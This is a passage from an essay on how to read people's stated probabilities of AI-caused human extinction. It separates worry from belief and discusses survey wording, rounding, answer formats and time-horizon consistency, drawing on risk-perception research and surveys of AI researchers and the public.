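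In another post for the Cultural Cognition Project, Kahan restricts the claim to dangers about which people have a genuine attitude. For Americans, these include climate change but not genetically modified food. He also does not think one attitude covers all dangers. When he ran a factor analysis on ratings of many risks, he found two independent dimensions. In *An integrative framework for mapping the psychological landscape of risk perception*, Jenkins, Lachlan and Osman (2024) found three dimensions behind people's views of consumer products: benefits, dread and individual responsibility.

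To decide the matter for AI, researchers would need at least two worry questions (W₁ and W₂) and two probability questions (P₁ and P₂), all about the same event and put to the same people. If a single attitude lies behind all four, each correlation is the product of two loadings. It follows that

r(W₁,W₂) × r(P₁,P₂) = r(W₁,P₁) × r(W₂,P₂)

Suppose the two worry answers correlate at 0.8, the two probability answers correlate at 0.8, and each worry answer correlates with each probability answer at 0.4. If one attitude explained all four answers, the product of the first two correlations would equal the product of two worry-probability correlations. The first product is 0.64 and the second is 0.16, so one attitude cannot explain the data. If all the correlations were about 0.8, Kahan would be right that one attitude explains both kinds of answer.

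The worry questions should not all use one format and the likelihood questions another. Some people tick the top of any scale that runs from "not at all" to "extremely". If only the worry questions used such a scale, this habit alone would make the answers to them agree with each other and not with the percentages. One worry question should therefore use a scale from 0 to 100, and one likelihood question should use words.

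Other evidence comes from factors that affect worry and stated probability differently. Among Ferrer's 94 respondents, greater severity raised fear while estimated likelihood fell slightly. If both answers expressed a single "boo", both should have risen. This suggests that likelihood and worry about illness overlap but are distinct. Kahan may be closer to the truth about climate change, where people have taken sides. AI may be becoming less like illness and more like climate change in this respect, as politicians and companies take sides on it.

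### What worries AI researchers most

In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London emailed almost 100,000 people who had published AI papers, and 7.6% responded. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) describes the 3,718 answers to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted these by hand into 51 categories, sometimes placing one answer in two or three. Malicious use was the most common worry (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Existential risk accounted for 3.4%. Another 4.0% named the problem of keeping AI aligned with human values or under control, and 1.0% named the loss of human agency, so existential risk and the two related worries together make up at most 8.4% of answers.

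Karanam, a member of the team, goes too far in the title *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*. The question asked for only one concern, so a researcher who was very worried about extinction but slightly more worried about misinformation would count only under misinformation.

For the same reason, the 3% does not conflict with the often-quoted survey of machine learning researchers. The median respondent in that survey put the chance of an outcome such as human extinction at 5%, according to Hoes and Gilardi (2025) in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Every researcher could believe the 5% figure and still not name extinction as their greatest worry. They might think misinformation is certain and already here, and extinction is improbable and far off.

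It is still odd for a researcher to give extinction a 5% probability and worry more about other dangers. A 5% chance of losing eight billion people is an expected loss of 400 million lives, so if she ranked dangers by expected deaths, extinction would almost certainly come first. Her worry may not follow expected harm, which would fit the risk-as-feelings hypothesis. Or she may not stand by her 5%, having given it only because somebody asked for a percentage. We can't tell which from the two surveys, because they sampled different people and neither asked anyone both questions.

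O'Donovan and colleagues found that 5% of researchers who thought artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as people across the board) was inevitable named existential risk or alignment as a concern, compared with 1% of those who did not. They also object to asking researchers for a probability of extinction, because it treats researchers as forecasters and hides their disagreement and uncertainty. But their own question doesn't measure how worried anyone was, so it counts a researcher with one mild concern the same as a researcher in despair.

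The same thing happened with radiation. Times Higher Education's *Signed-up members of the at-risk register* describes a European survey ten years after the Chernobyl accident. Many more people thought they might get cancer from the accident than experts estimated would. Yet when the researchers asked an open question about what worried people, unemployment emerged as a key risk.

### Warnings about extinction and concern about present harms

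Hoes and Gilardi tested whether warnings about extinction distract people from the harms AI does now. In 2024 they ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity's survival, some read about present harms such as bias, and some read about benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the style uniform.

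The extinction items raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower ratings of present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read the extinction items rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a borderline result after correction for multiple comparisons, but in the third they rated it 0.11 points higher. People in every group rated present harms as more likely than existential ones.

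These results are evidence against a simple distraction effect on readers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, points out that the results don't show whether talk of extinction draws funding and regulators' attention away from present harms.

These results also bear on Kahan's argument. Ratings of existential and present risks loaded on different factors, which would not happen if both expressed a single "boo" to AI. The first experiment gave a hint of such a general reaction, because the extinction items also raised the rated capability of AI to cause present harms by 0.18 points, but this effect was smaller and no longer clear in the third experiment.

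Hoes and Gilardi describe their respondents as more concerned about present harms, and in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* Gilardi calls them "much more worried". But this claim rests on ratings of what AI could cause, how likely it was within ten years, and how large the impact would be. Somebody can rate misinformation nine out of ten for likelihood without worrying about it. O'Donovan's team made the reverse inference, asking about worry and drawing conclusions about how seriously researchers take extinction. Both inferences assume that people worry more about what they think is more likely.

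### Four kinds of respondent

Suppose researchers ask 100 people how likely they think a catastrophe is and how worried they are about it, then divide them at a probability of 5% and at the middle of the worry scale. The counts are invented.

| | States 5% or more | States less than 5% |
|---|---|---|
| **High worry** | 35 | 15 |
| **Low worry** | 15 | 35 |

Anna, Ben and Carla all belong among the 35 at the top left. The 15 worried people with low figures resemble Ferrer and colleagues' example of people who know a brain tumour is very unlikely but fear one anyway. The 15 calm people with high figures might include a researcher who has said 20% for ten years and isn't worried. The people at the bottom right think nothing will happen and aren't worried.

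The correlation in this table is 0.4, about the same as for the single illnesses above. At least four different histories would produce it:

- **Belief causes worry.** Half the people have come to believe that the chance is 5% or more. Of these, 70% become worried, against 30% of the rest.
- **Worry causes belief.** Half the people were worried to begin with. Of these, 70% come to believe in a chance of 5% or more, against 30% of the rest.
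- **Something else causes both.** Half the people follow alarming news about AI. Of these, 82% become worried and 82% come to believe in a high chance, against 18% of the rest, and neither reaction affects the other.
- **Worry causes the answer only.** Half the people are worried, and 70% of them write a high figure as a warning, whatever they believe. Of the calm people, 30% write one because they believe it.

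Each gives the same four counts, so no statistic calculated from the table can distinguish between them. A larger sample would only make the counts more exact. In a 2013 post for the Cultural Cognition Project, Kahan warned against using people's feelings about climate risks to explain their concern about climate change, because both may measure the same thing, in which case neither causes the other.

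Asking the same people twice, some months apart, would narrow the possible explanations. If, among those who gave the same probability in January, the more worried gave higher ones in June than the less worried, that would suggest Ben's route, although alarming news in the meantime could still have caused the difference.

A listener learns more from a single speaker when her worry and her stated probability don't match. The calm researcher's 20% can hardly be a report of present fear, though she may have other reasons to exaggerate. If someone says she is terrified and puts the chance at 1%, her terror evidently didn't set her number. If a frightened person says 10%, the listener can't tell whether fear set the number.

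### Wording and order

Both questions should name the same event and the same deadline. "How worried are you about AI?" invites people to think of their jobs, and a weak correlation with the probability of extinction would then mean nothing. A survey could ask:

1. "What one thing most worries you about AI?"
2. "How likely do you think it is that AI will cause human extinction by the end of 2036?" (a percentage, or "don't know")
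3. "How worried are you that AI will cause human extinction by the end of 2036?" (from "not at all" to "extremely")

The open question has to come before the others, because more people would name extinction if they had just been asked about it. The "don't know" option matters because without it some people will refuse to answer and others will invent a number. The lack of such an option may be why 107 of Riedinger's 1,018 respondents skipped the percentage question. "Worried" is a better word than "concerned", which people can take as a feeling or as an opinion about what deserves attention. The question "How big a risk is it?" mixes likelihood with severity.

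The order of the likelihood and worry questions is harder to choose. If worry comes first, it may evoke a feeling that influences the percentage. If likelihood comes first, Carla has had no other way to express her alarm, so she writes 10. Researchers can reduce this problem by telling people beforehand that the survey will ask both how likely extinction is and how worried they are about it. They should then give half the sample one order and half the other. Kahan shows the dangers he asks about in random order on separate screens to discourage comparison, and the same precaution makes sense here.

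If people who answer the worry question first give higher percentages, the feeling it evoked has probably affected their estimates. A survey with room for only one order should make the announcement, then ask for the percentage before asking about worry. Later, it should ask about worry and likelihood again in a different format, so that researchers can estimate the noise in each answer and check whether all four answers reflect a single attitude.

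## What probability words, round percentages and answer formats convey

Somebody who thinks AI might kill everyone could call this "a real possibility", "a coin toss", "at least 10%" or "a 1 in 20 chance". These are all inexact reports of a belief. People understand the same phrase differently, they round their numbers, and the same person can give very different figures when a researcher changes the answer format. This happens with calm people too, so anyone looking for worry in a figure first has to know how inexact figures are without it.

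### Giving words fixed numbers

The same phrase can convey very different odds to different people. In 1951 the CIA's Office of National Estimates warned that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". A State Department official asked Sherman Kent, a Yale historian who helped to run the office, what this meant. Kent said he personally put the odds at about 65-35 in favour of an attack, which was much higher than the official had assumed. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20-80 to 80-20.

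In a 1964 essay, *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent set out a table to prevent such misunderstandings. "Probable" would mean about 75%, give or take 12 points, and "almost certainly not" about 7%, give or take 5. He wanted analysts to keep "possible" for events whose odds they could not estimate, and never to strengthen it with a word like "serious". Some colleagues, whom he called poets, thought that numbers made estimates seem more precise than they were, and the table did not catch on.

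*Words or Numbers?* (Bodenberger and Thommes, 2025) reports that psychologists have since found the same disagreement among readers of weather forecasts, medical advice and climate reports. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives its phrases official ranges, such as 0 to 33% for "unlikely", but readers often interpret them differently. Printing the range beside the phrase brings readers closer to the intended meaning. Mandel and Irwin (2023) showed 1,202 people probabilities as words, numbers or both. Those who saw numbers, with or without words, agreed better with the official scheme and distinguished low probabilities from high ones more clearly.

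Speakers prefer to give probabilities in words, though listeners prefer to receive numbers. Bodenberger and Thommes attribute the speakers' preference to self-protection, since a vague forecaster can keep her credibility after an error. This slightly favours reading a volunteered P(doom) as a belief, because someone who only wanted to express alarm could have said "terrifying" without risking their credibility. But most public figures give a number because an interviewer asked for one, so they didn't choose the riskier form themselves.

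### The same phrase sounds likelier for a worse outcome

In 1990, Elke Weber and Denis Hilton studied how people translate phrases such as "a slight chance" into numbers when the phrases refer to different medical conditions. The numbers depended on how severe the condition was and how common people believed it to be. These influences are hard to separate because severe illnesses tend to be rarer than mild ones.

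Adam Harris and Adam Corner separated the effects of severity and frequency in 2011 by varying how bad an event would be while keeping its frequency the same. In three studies, people took the same phrase to mean a higher probability when the event was severe than when it was more neutral. Jean-François Bonnefon and Gaëlle Villejoubert had earlier proposed that one reason is that listeners think the speaker is being tactful. A patient told she will "possibly" go deaf may suspect that the doctor is softening bad news, and so read the word as "probably".

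Even without feeling fear, a listener may infer a higher probability from the same phrase when the outcome is worse, and the inference may be correct. But it can also lead the listener to hear alarm in a statement that had none. When Paul Christiano spoke of "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic loss of control, some people may have heard a larger number than they would have heard in "a meaningful risk of delays". A reporter who then writes "experts see a substantial chance" passes the larger number on. If people translate their own phrases the same way, a speaker who thinks "a small chance" and is asked for a percentage may write a higher one for extinction than for a flat tyre.

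### Phrases that make people think of the event, or of its absence

The psychologists Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun noticed that phrases for similar probabilities can lead to opposite conclusions. "There is some possibility" makes people think of reasons why an event might happen, while "it is quite uncertain" makes them think of reasons why it might not. In an experiment they published in 1999, most people recommended a medical treatment when they read that there was some possibility it would help. Only about a third did when they read that this was quite uncertain, although people assigned the two phrases similar probabilities.

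Speakers can also draw attention to one outcome by how they phrase a percentage. Kent's range for "almost certainly not" ran from 2% to 12%, so a person who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 10% could say, by Kent's definition, that AI will almost certainly not kill everyone. Few people who give that figure would put it that way. Choosing "a 10% chance that AI kills everyone" over "a 90% chance that it doesn't" shows which outcome they want others to think about, and perhaps which one worries them, but both phrases express the same credence.

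Someone whose credence wavers between 8% and 13% could say "at least 10%" or "no more than 10%" with about equal justification. But the first phrase leads listeners to imagine higher numbers, and the second leads them to imagine lower ones.

### Fifty-fifty

When a survey asks for a percentage, far more people answer 50 than 45 or 55. Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued in 1999 that many of them are using 50 in place of a missing "don't know" option, as people use "fifty-fifty" in conversation, rather than reporting even odds.

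Answers of 50 matter most when the event is rare, because they are then huge overestimates. Fischhoff, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues found that American teenagers put their chance of dying within the next year at close to 20% on average, although fewer than one in a thousand teenagers die in a year. Many had answered 50. Teenagers who faced more danger, for instance in neighbourhoods they considered unsafe, still tended to give higher figures. The answers are therefore useful for comparing teenagers with each other, but their average is a very poor forecast.

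The form of the question also affects how many people answer 50. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018) gave some respondents an empty box and others a line from 0% to 100%. In one version, clicking on the line brought up a magnifier. Both versions of the line reduced answers of 50%, 0% and 100%, especially among people who were poor with numbers. Mandel and Irwin likewise found fewer excess answers of 50 when people saw numbers than when they saw only words.

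In 2026, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about half and compared it to tossing a coin, according to the Czech technology site SMARTmania. He was speaking in one of the interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research filmed with current and former staff of leading AI laboratories. The comparison is ambiguous. He may have meant a definite 50%, since the odds of a fair coin are known exactly, but people also say "it's a coin toss" when they can't choose between two outcomes.

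A researcher at a laboratory is less likely than a teenager to write 50 because he has no better idea. But instead of guessing from Irving's profession, a listener could ask him about related events, some of which include others. Extinction by 2035 has to be less likely than extinction by 2100, unless the later years carry no risk, and extinction has to be less likely than either extinction or a permanent loss of control. If he answers 50% to all of these, he probably means that he doesn't know. Answers of 20%, 50% and 65% would show that his 50% is part of a view about how the danger unfolds.

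### What 5% and 10% do

Most people round the probabilities they state. Two economists, Charles Manski and Francesca Molinari, examined answers to many probability questions in a large American survey of older people and found mostly multiples of five, with finer answers near 0 and 100. Some people used little besides 0, 50 and 100. Manski and Molinari inferred each person's rounding habit from all of her answers and then treated each answer as a range. If a woman's other answers are 30, 70 and 90, her 10% could stand for anything from 5% to 15%. If they are 32, 71 and 4, her 10% is probably close to 10%.

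Rounding matters more near zero. Suppose a person thinks the chance of extinction is one in a thousand. The nearest whole percentage is 0, but she takes 0 to mean impossible, so she gives the smallest number she normally uses instead. If that number is 1, she overstates her belief tenfold; if it is 5, fiftyfold; and if it is 10, a hundredfold. She could give any of these answers without being worried.

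Roundness alone is therefore poor evidence of worry. Anna, who believes her 10%, and Carla, who uses it as a warning, would both give a round number. It is also more honest to state a belief this uncertain as 10% than as 11.3%. Fine distinctions can still be useful for other questions. When Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues grouped several hundred thousand forecasts from a geopolitical tournament into the ranges that phrases like "likely" cover, the forecasts became less accurate. But those forecasters could learn to mean different things by 10% and 12% because they got regular feedback on questions that were soon settled, and no such feedback exists for extinction.

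Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, another of Palisade's interviewees, put the chance of human extinction at no less than 10%, and SMARTmania reports that he considers this absurdly high. He presumably meant that it is an absurd risk for humanity to run, since he would have lowered the estimate if he thought it was too high. His remark makes it less likely that he said 10% just to mean "small". He seems to have compared the figure with the risks that people accept elsewhere, which makes sense only if he meant it as a number. Nanda's figure is lower than Lina Khan's optimistic 15%, but he meant it as the more frightening one.

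In such talk, people often use 5% and 10% the way Kent's office used "serious possibility". These numbers are small enough to sound reasonable and large enough to call for a response, so a speaker may choose them whatever she believes, as Carla did. If she means the number as a forecast and not just as "small but serious", she should be able to say which event it covers and by when, why she rejects 2% and 30%, and what probability she would give a milder disaster. Evan Hubinger's ">10% within the next decade" has a deadline, but SMARTmania gives none for Irving's estimate or Nanda's. Without a deadline, even a very small yearly risk can add up to 10%.

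### A median of 5%, then 1 in 15 million

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament between experts and superforecasters (people with a measured record of accurate forecasts), also asked members of the public about the same threats to humanity. The results are striking evidence that the form of an answer can strongly affect the probability people state. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described them to Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

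The institute recruited 912 college graduates through Prolific, a website that supplies paid survey participants. When asked for percentages, they gave median estimates of a 5% chance that humanity would be extinct by 2100 and a 2% chance that AI would cause it. These figures fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts. Karger's first thought was that the institute might have saved effort by asking random people on the internet.

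The researchers then went back to the same group and showed them the chances of about ten events. For example, a tossed coin lands tails 1 time in 2, a person's lifetime chance of dying from lightning is 1 in 300,000, and a random newborn has a 1 in 10 million chance of becoming US president. They then asked people to fill in X so that extinction had a "1 in X" chance. The median was now 1 in 15 million for human extinction by 2100 and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

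As 5% is 1 in 20, the first answer had fallen by a factor of 750,000, and the AI figure by a factor of 600,000. The expected number of deaths had fallen from 400 million to about 530. At least half of the respondents now thought humanity was less likely to die out this century than a given baby was to become president.

Both medians can't be close to what these people believed, and neither has a special claim to be. The institute also changed two things at once, the form of the answer and the examples, so its results fill only two of the four cells needed to tell the effects apart:

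| | Answer as a percentage | Answer as "1 in X" |
|---|---|---|
| **No examples** | median 5% | not tried |
| **Low-probability examples** | not tried | median 1 in 15 million |

### Why the answers fell

One explanation is anchoring, which means that people start from a number they have just seen and don't move far enough from it. Anyone who has just read "1 in 300,000" and "1 in 10 million" has very small probabilities in mind. To check this, the institute removed the lowest examples from the list in a further survey, and several people then chose the lowest number left. If the answers depend on where the list ends, they can hardly measure beliefs.

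Karger pointed out that these people might instead have been trying to tell him they thought the risk was very low. That would be response substitution, as in Carla's case, but in the opposite direction. Somebody who picks the lowest option on the list may mean "this is silly", so people can use 1 in 30 million to express an attitude just as they can use 10%.

The scale may explain part of the change. People mostly see percentages between 1 and 99, for things like elections and rain, and odds of 1 in a million when they hear about lotteries. In the comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one reader suggested that some people want to say that extinction is possible but extremely unlikely. Such a person would enter 1% or 2% in a percentage box, but one in many millions in a "1 in X" box. Khan's 15% would be a more extreme case of the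 same thing. On this account, the respondent has a stable opinion in words, but may never have had a credence precise enough to separate 2% from one in a million.

The same chance also feels larger or smaller depending on how it is expressed. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally find "5%" less risky than "1 in 20 people". Miroslav Sirota, a psychologist at the University of Essex, has studied a claimed "1-in-X" effect, in which 1 in 12 seems likelier than 3 in 36. To convey the same faint sense of danger, someone would thus state a smaller chance as "1 in X" than as a percentage. But such a slight difference in feeling is unlikely to account for a factor of 750,000.

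Poor numeracy is a third candidate, and the one Karger stressed. He thinks that people who give a low number often don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000, and that examples can teach them. He asked Luisa Rodriguez, his interviewer, for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. When he told her about lightning, she moved to about 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure, which he put at around 1 in 50,000. The example raised her number, so a list of rare events does not always lower people's answers. Goldstein and Rothschild (2014), in *Lay understanding of probability distributions*, similarly found that laypeople's statistical intuitions can be highly accurate and depend strongly on how researchers elicit them.

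But extinction, unlike lightning or stings, has no known death rate that a list could teach. Knowing that lightning kills 1 person in 300,000 helps someone estimate the risk from stings because the two are alike, but it doesn't help her judge whether people will build machines they can't control. A list could teach her to use small numbers and still give her no reason to prefer 1 in 30 million to 1 in 300 as the chance of extinction.

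Worry cannot explain the fall by itself, because the respondents were the same people, and nothing suggests that they became hundreds of thousands of times less worried between the surveys. It could explain part of the first answer, if some people wrote 5% to sound an alarm and the list then made them think about odds. Researchers could find out by measuring worry and filling in the two empty cells:

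- If anchoring is at work, the examples should lower the answers in both formats, and a list of commoner events, such as the 1 in 100 lifetime chance of dying in a car accident, should raise them.
- If the scale is at work, "1 in X" should lower the answers even when people see no examples.
- If numeracy is at work, the examples should make answers about stings and bicycle accidents more accurate, and the fall for extinction should be steepest among people who score badly on a test of numeracy.
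- If people use percentages to express worry, worry should predict their percentages better than it predicts their "1 in X" answers.

The explanations can all be true. It would also help to know whether the people who gave the highest percentages were the ones who gave the highest odds. If so, both formats rank people the same way, and Dan Kahan's advice about risk scales, to compare people and ignore the values themselves, would apply to the public's P(doom) as well.

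None of this shows that an expert's 10% would fall in the same way. By the time of the interview, the institute had not tried the "1 in X" question on experts or superforecasters. One of its employees, commenting in a personal capacity, expected smaller effects in both groups, since most experts had already thought about the matter and superforecasters are used to probabilities. Another reader replied that an effect smaller than a millionfold could still be a thousandfold. Expertise doesn't remove such effects entirely. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) asked AI researchers some questions by giving a probability and asking for the year, and others by giving a year and asking for the probability. The two forms are logically equivalent, but the researchers did not treat them that way.

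A listener can try a small version of the survey on a single speaker. If the speaker says 10%, the listener can point out that this is ten times the lifetime chance of dying in a car accident, then ask for the estimate again. Many of the institute's respondents would probably not have kept to 10% after hearing the comparison.

### Looking for a better question

In September 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that it would study tiny probabilities directly. Forecasting Research Institute and Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, write that people usually treat a very unlikely event as if it couldn't happen, but when asked to think about it, they treat it as much likelier than it is. Asking people about extinction in a survey may therefore inflate their estimates.

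The researchers planned to test whether top forecasters could judge very small probabilities consistently, and whether they could judge them accurately in simulated worlds where the researchers know the true probabilities. They also considered asking only for comparisons, such as whether extinction is more likely than death by lightning. A reader, Stan Pinsent, suggested letting people first choose an order of magnitude, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then narrow it down. He also proposed showing people what their answers imply. Under his proposal, someone who gives 1% for extinction from all biological causes and 0.8% for natural pandemics would learn that her answers attribute 80% of the risk to natural pandemics, and could then revise them.

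By September 2024, Karger's collaborator Pavel Atanasov was leading a large experiment on such questions. Early data showed that some ways of asking produced more accurate forecasts of unlikely events than others, but the team had answers from only a few hundred people, and Karger did not know whether the result would hold. Even if one way of asking clearly did best, it would have been tested on events like lightning deaths. Using it for extinction would also require assuming that people make the same kind of errors about both.

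### High averages without worry

Careless answers can also produce a high average. Suppose that everybody in a sample believes the chance of extinction is 0.1%. Nine people in ten say so, and one in ten, bored or confused, picks a number at random between 0 and 100. The random answers average 50, so the mean of the whole sample is

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.09%

The mean is about 51 times what anyone believes, even though no respondent is worried. The median, or middle answer, is still 0.1% and stays there until about half the sample answers at random.

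Errors near zero are lopsided because a person who believes 0.1% can overstate it by 99 points but understate it by only a tenth of a point. The average answer can be too high even when people overstate and understate by the same factor. If half the people who believe 0.1% answer 1% and the other half answer 0.01%, their mean is about 0.5%, five times too high. According to *Assessing Human Judgment Forecasts in the Rapid Spread of the Mpox Outbreak* (2024), experts, practised forecasters and laypeople have often given positive probabilities to near-impossible events. It recommends comparing a forecasting site that forbids an answer of zero with one that allows it, since forbidding zero might by itself produce some of these positive answers.

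This is a reason to ask whether a published figure is a mean or a median. The institute's 5% was a median, so at least half of those people wrote 5% or more, and a careless minority cannot have produced the figure. The explanation must lie in the scale, numeracy, worry or what they believed. SMARTmania also reports on a December 2024 survey of AI researchers by AI Impacts, a research group. The 1,489 people who answered a question about human extinction or permanent, severe loss of power gave a mean of 18% and a median of 10%. If a tenth of them had answered at random, the others would still have averaged about 14%.

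Random answers can also mislead a researcher who compares worry with probability. Suppose 10 of the last section's 100 imaginary respondents had ticked everything at random. Nine or ten of them would have given 5% or more, and about half of those would have reported little worry. These five or so would make up roughly a third of the 15 respondents who reported little worry but a high probability, and a researcher might mistake them for people whose beliefs are not influenced by fear.

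To find respondents who are inattentive or do not understand percentages, researchers can add a question about a known tiny chance, such as that of dying from lightning. If someone answers 60%, her answer about AI is no more reliable. If the whole sample averages 5% for lightning as well, researchers can learn nothing about AI from its 5% average for extinction.

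## Varying the severity and the time horizon

Someone who believes there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years must, to be consistent, believe the chance within a hundred years is at least 10%. She must also give at least a 10% chance to AI killing a million people or more, since that includes killing everyone. Worry doesn't have to follow these rules. She can dread extinction by 2036 and extinction by 2126 equally, and dread either far more than a smaller disaster she thinks is more likely. So researchers can vary the size or date of the disaster and check whether people's stated probabilities follow the rules for beliefs.

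Scope insensitivity means giving nearly the same answer when the size, severity or duration in the question changes greatly. In the best-known example, from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and his colleagues asked people how much they would pay to keep migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. People offered $80 on average to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. The usual explanation is that they pictured one bird soaked in oil and chose an amount based on how that image made them feel.

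### Known probabilities that people ignore

Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee found something similar for probabilities in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001). They asked people how much they would pay to avoid a risk. The median answer was $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20, and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. For a brief, painful but harmless electric shock, the answers were $7 and $10. Rottenstreich and Hsee concluded that people who have strong feelings about an outcome notice whether it is possible but give little weight to how probable it is.

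In another of their experiments, most people preferred $50 to a kiss from a favourite film star when they could have either for certain, but preferred the kiss when each came with a 1% chance. *Many Labs 2* (2018), a large replication project, repeated this experiment with more than 7,000 people and did not find the reversal. It did not repeat the shock experiment.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein coined the term "probability neglect" for the habit of focusing on a terrible outcome and disregarding how unlikely it is. In 2002 he reported asking law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from drinking water. When he described the cancer plainly, the median rose from $25 for a risk of one in a million to $100 for one in 100,000. When he described it gruesomely, the median was $100 for both risks.

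In all these experiments, the researcher supplied the probability and people decided what it was worth to them, whereas somebody who states a P(doom) has to come up with the probability herself. Probability neglect therefore predicts most directly that a frightened person would support the same policies at 1% as at 10%. It predicts that her stated probability would stay flat only if she bases it on her fear. In that case, 1% and 10% would feel much the same to her, and she could not tell from her fear that she had picked the wrong one.

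### When a worse outcome seems likelier

In *Estimating the Probability of Negative Events* (2009), Adam Harris, Adam Corner and Ulrike Hahn tested whether people judge an event more likely when it is worse. They showed participants a display that represented the probability objectively, so participants were unlikely to have different information about mild and severe events. Participants still judged a controllable event more likely when its consequences were extremely bad than when they were more neutral.

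Harris, Corner and Hahn proposed that people take the consequences of being wrong into account, not that fear distorts their beliefs. If underestimating a danger is worse than overestimating it, an unsure person does better to err on the high side, as a traveller does by allowing an hour for a forty-minute drive to the airport.

The size of this effect is easy to work out. Suppose each percentage point of underestimation costs k times as much as a point of overestimation. Raising the estimate by a point saves k if the right figure is higher and costs 1 if it is lower. It pays to go on raising the estimate until the chance that the right figure is lower reaches

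k / (k + 1)

A person might be 50% sure that the right figure for extinction is below 1%, and 90% sure that it is below 10%. If underestimating and overestimating are equally bad, k is 1 and she should say 1%. If underestimating is nine times as bad, k is 9 and she should say 10%, even though her evidence and mood are the same.

Carla exaggerated her figure to express alarm, whereas this person chose a cautious figure for planning. Anyone who multiplied that figure by eight billion lives would count her caution twice. A survey could separate caution from belief by asking for a best guess that no decision depends on, and then for the figure a government should use for planning. The explanation also implies that caution should affect estimates less when nobody can do anything about a danger, because an underestimate then does no harm. People usually state a P(doom) because they want somebody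 to act on it, so caution may well affect those figures.

### What a forecast must do

People can judge a specific event more likely than a broader one that includes it, even when nothing frightens them. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters for the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The average answer was 0.14%. Another group gave an average of 0.47% to a longer story in which the Soviet Union invaded Poland and the two countries then suspended relations. The invasion made the story more believable by giving a reason for the suspension, although requiring both events made it less probable.

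Dread may produce the same mistake. In 1993 Eric Johnson and colleagues reported that people would pay an average of $14.12 for flight insurance against death by terrorism and $12.03 for flight insurance against death from any cause.

For longer periods the arithmetic needs a hazard rate, which is the chance that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. If the hazard rate is h every year, the chance that the event happens within T years is

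p = 1 − (1 − h)^T

If the chance of extinction is 10% in every decade, the chance of surviving ten decades is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%, so the chance of extinction within a hundred years is about 65%. Under the same assumption of constant risk, a 5% chance in a hundred years implies about 0.5% in ten.

A person's own two answers can be compared with this standard by an index:

ln(1 − p₁₀₀) / ln(1 − p₁₀)

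Here p₁₀ and p₁₀₀ are her probabilities for ten and a hundred years. Logarithms turn the multiplication of survival chances into addition, so the index is the hazard she sees in the whole century divided by the hazard she sees in its first decade. A constant hazard gives 10. Complete insensitivity to the horizon gives 1, and an index below 1 is impossible for a coherent forecast. For somebody who says 10% for ten years, the index works out as follows:

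| Her figure for 100 years | Index | Share of the century's hazard in the first decade |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0 | 100% |
| 20% | 2.1 | 47% |
| 40% | 4.8 | 21% |
| 65% | 10.0 | 10% |
| 80% | 15.3 | 7% |

If the hazard is constant, the index for any other pair of periods is the longer period divided by the shorter. Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner report a test of this kind in *Superforecasting* (2015). Ordinary forecasters gave a 40% chance that the Assad government in Syria would fall within three months and 41% that it would fall within six. Their index is 1.03, while a constant hazard would give 2. Superforecasters said 15% and 24%, an index of 1.7. Few of the ordinary forecasters can have been terrified that Assad would fall, so an index near 1 is weak evidence of worry unless calmer people do better on the same question.

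The arithmetic also helps compare public estimates, which cover very different periods. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) adds to the estimates from Evan Hubinger and Geoffrey Irving a reported 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who assumed no regulation or coordinated slowdown. If the annual risk is constant, Hubinger's floor of 10% in a decade is about 1% a year and Williams's estimate is 33% a year. Irving's 50% comes to 6.7% a year if he meant the next decade, but only 0.7% if he meant the next century, which is lower than Hubinger's. Jensen Huang spoke only of the period to 2030. Hubinger's 10% implies about 4% by then, so the two disagree by less than the difference between their stated numbers.

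Logic requires worse outcomes to get equal or lower probabilities, but there is no benchmark for how much lower, as the constant hazard provides for time horizons. Somebody who gives 10% to AI killing at least a million people and 10% to AI killing everyone is claiming that any AI disaster that killed a million people would kill everyone. A few people do believe this, because they expect that a hostile superintelligence would not stop until everyone was dead. Most would probably revise one of the numbers if they saw the implication.

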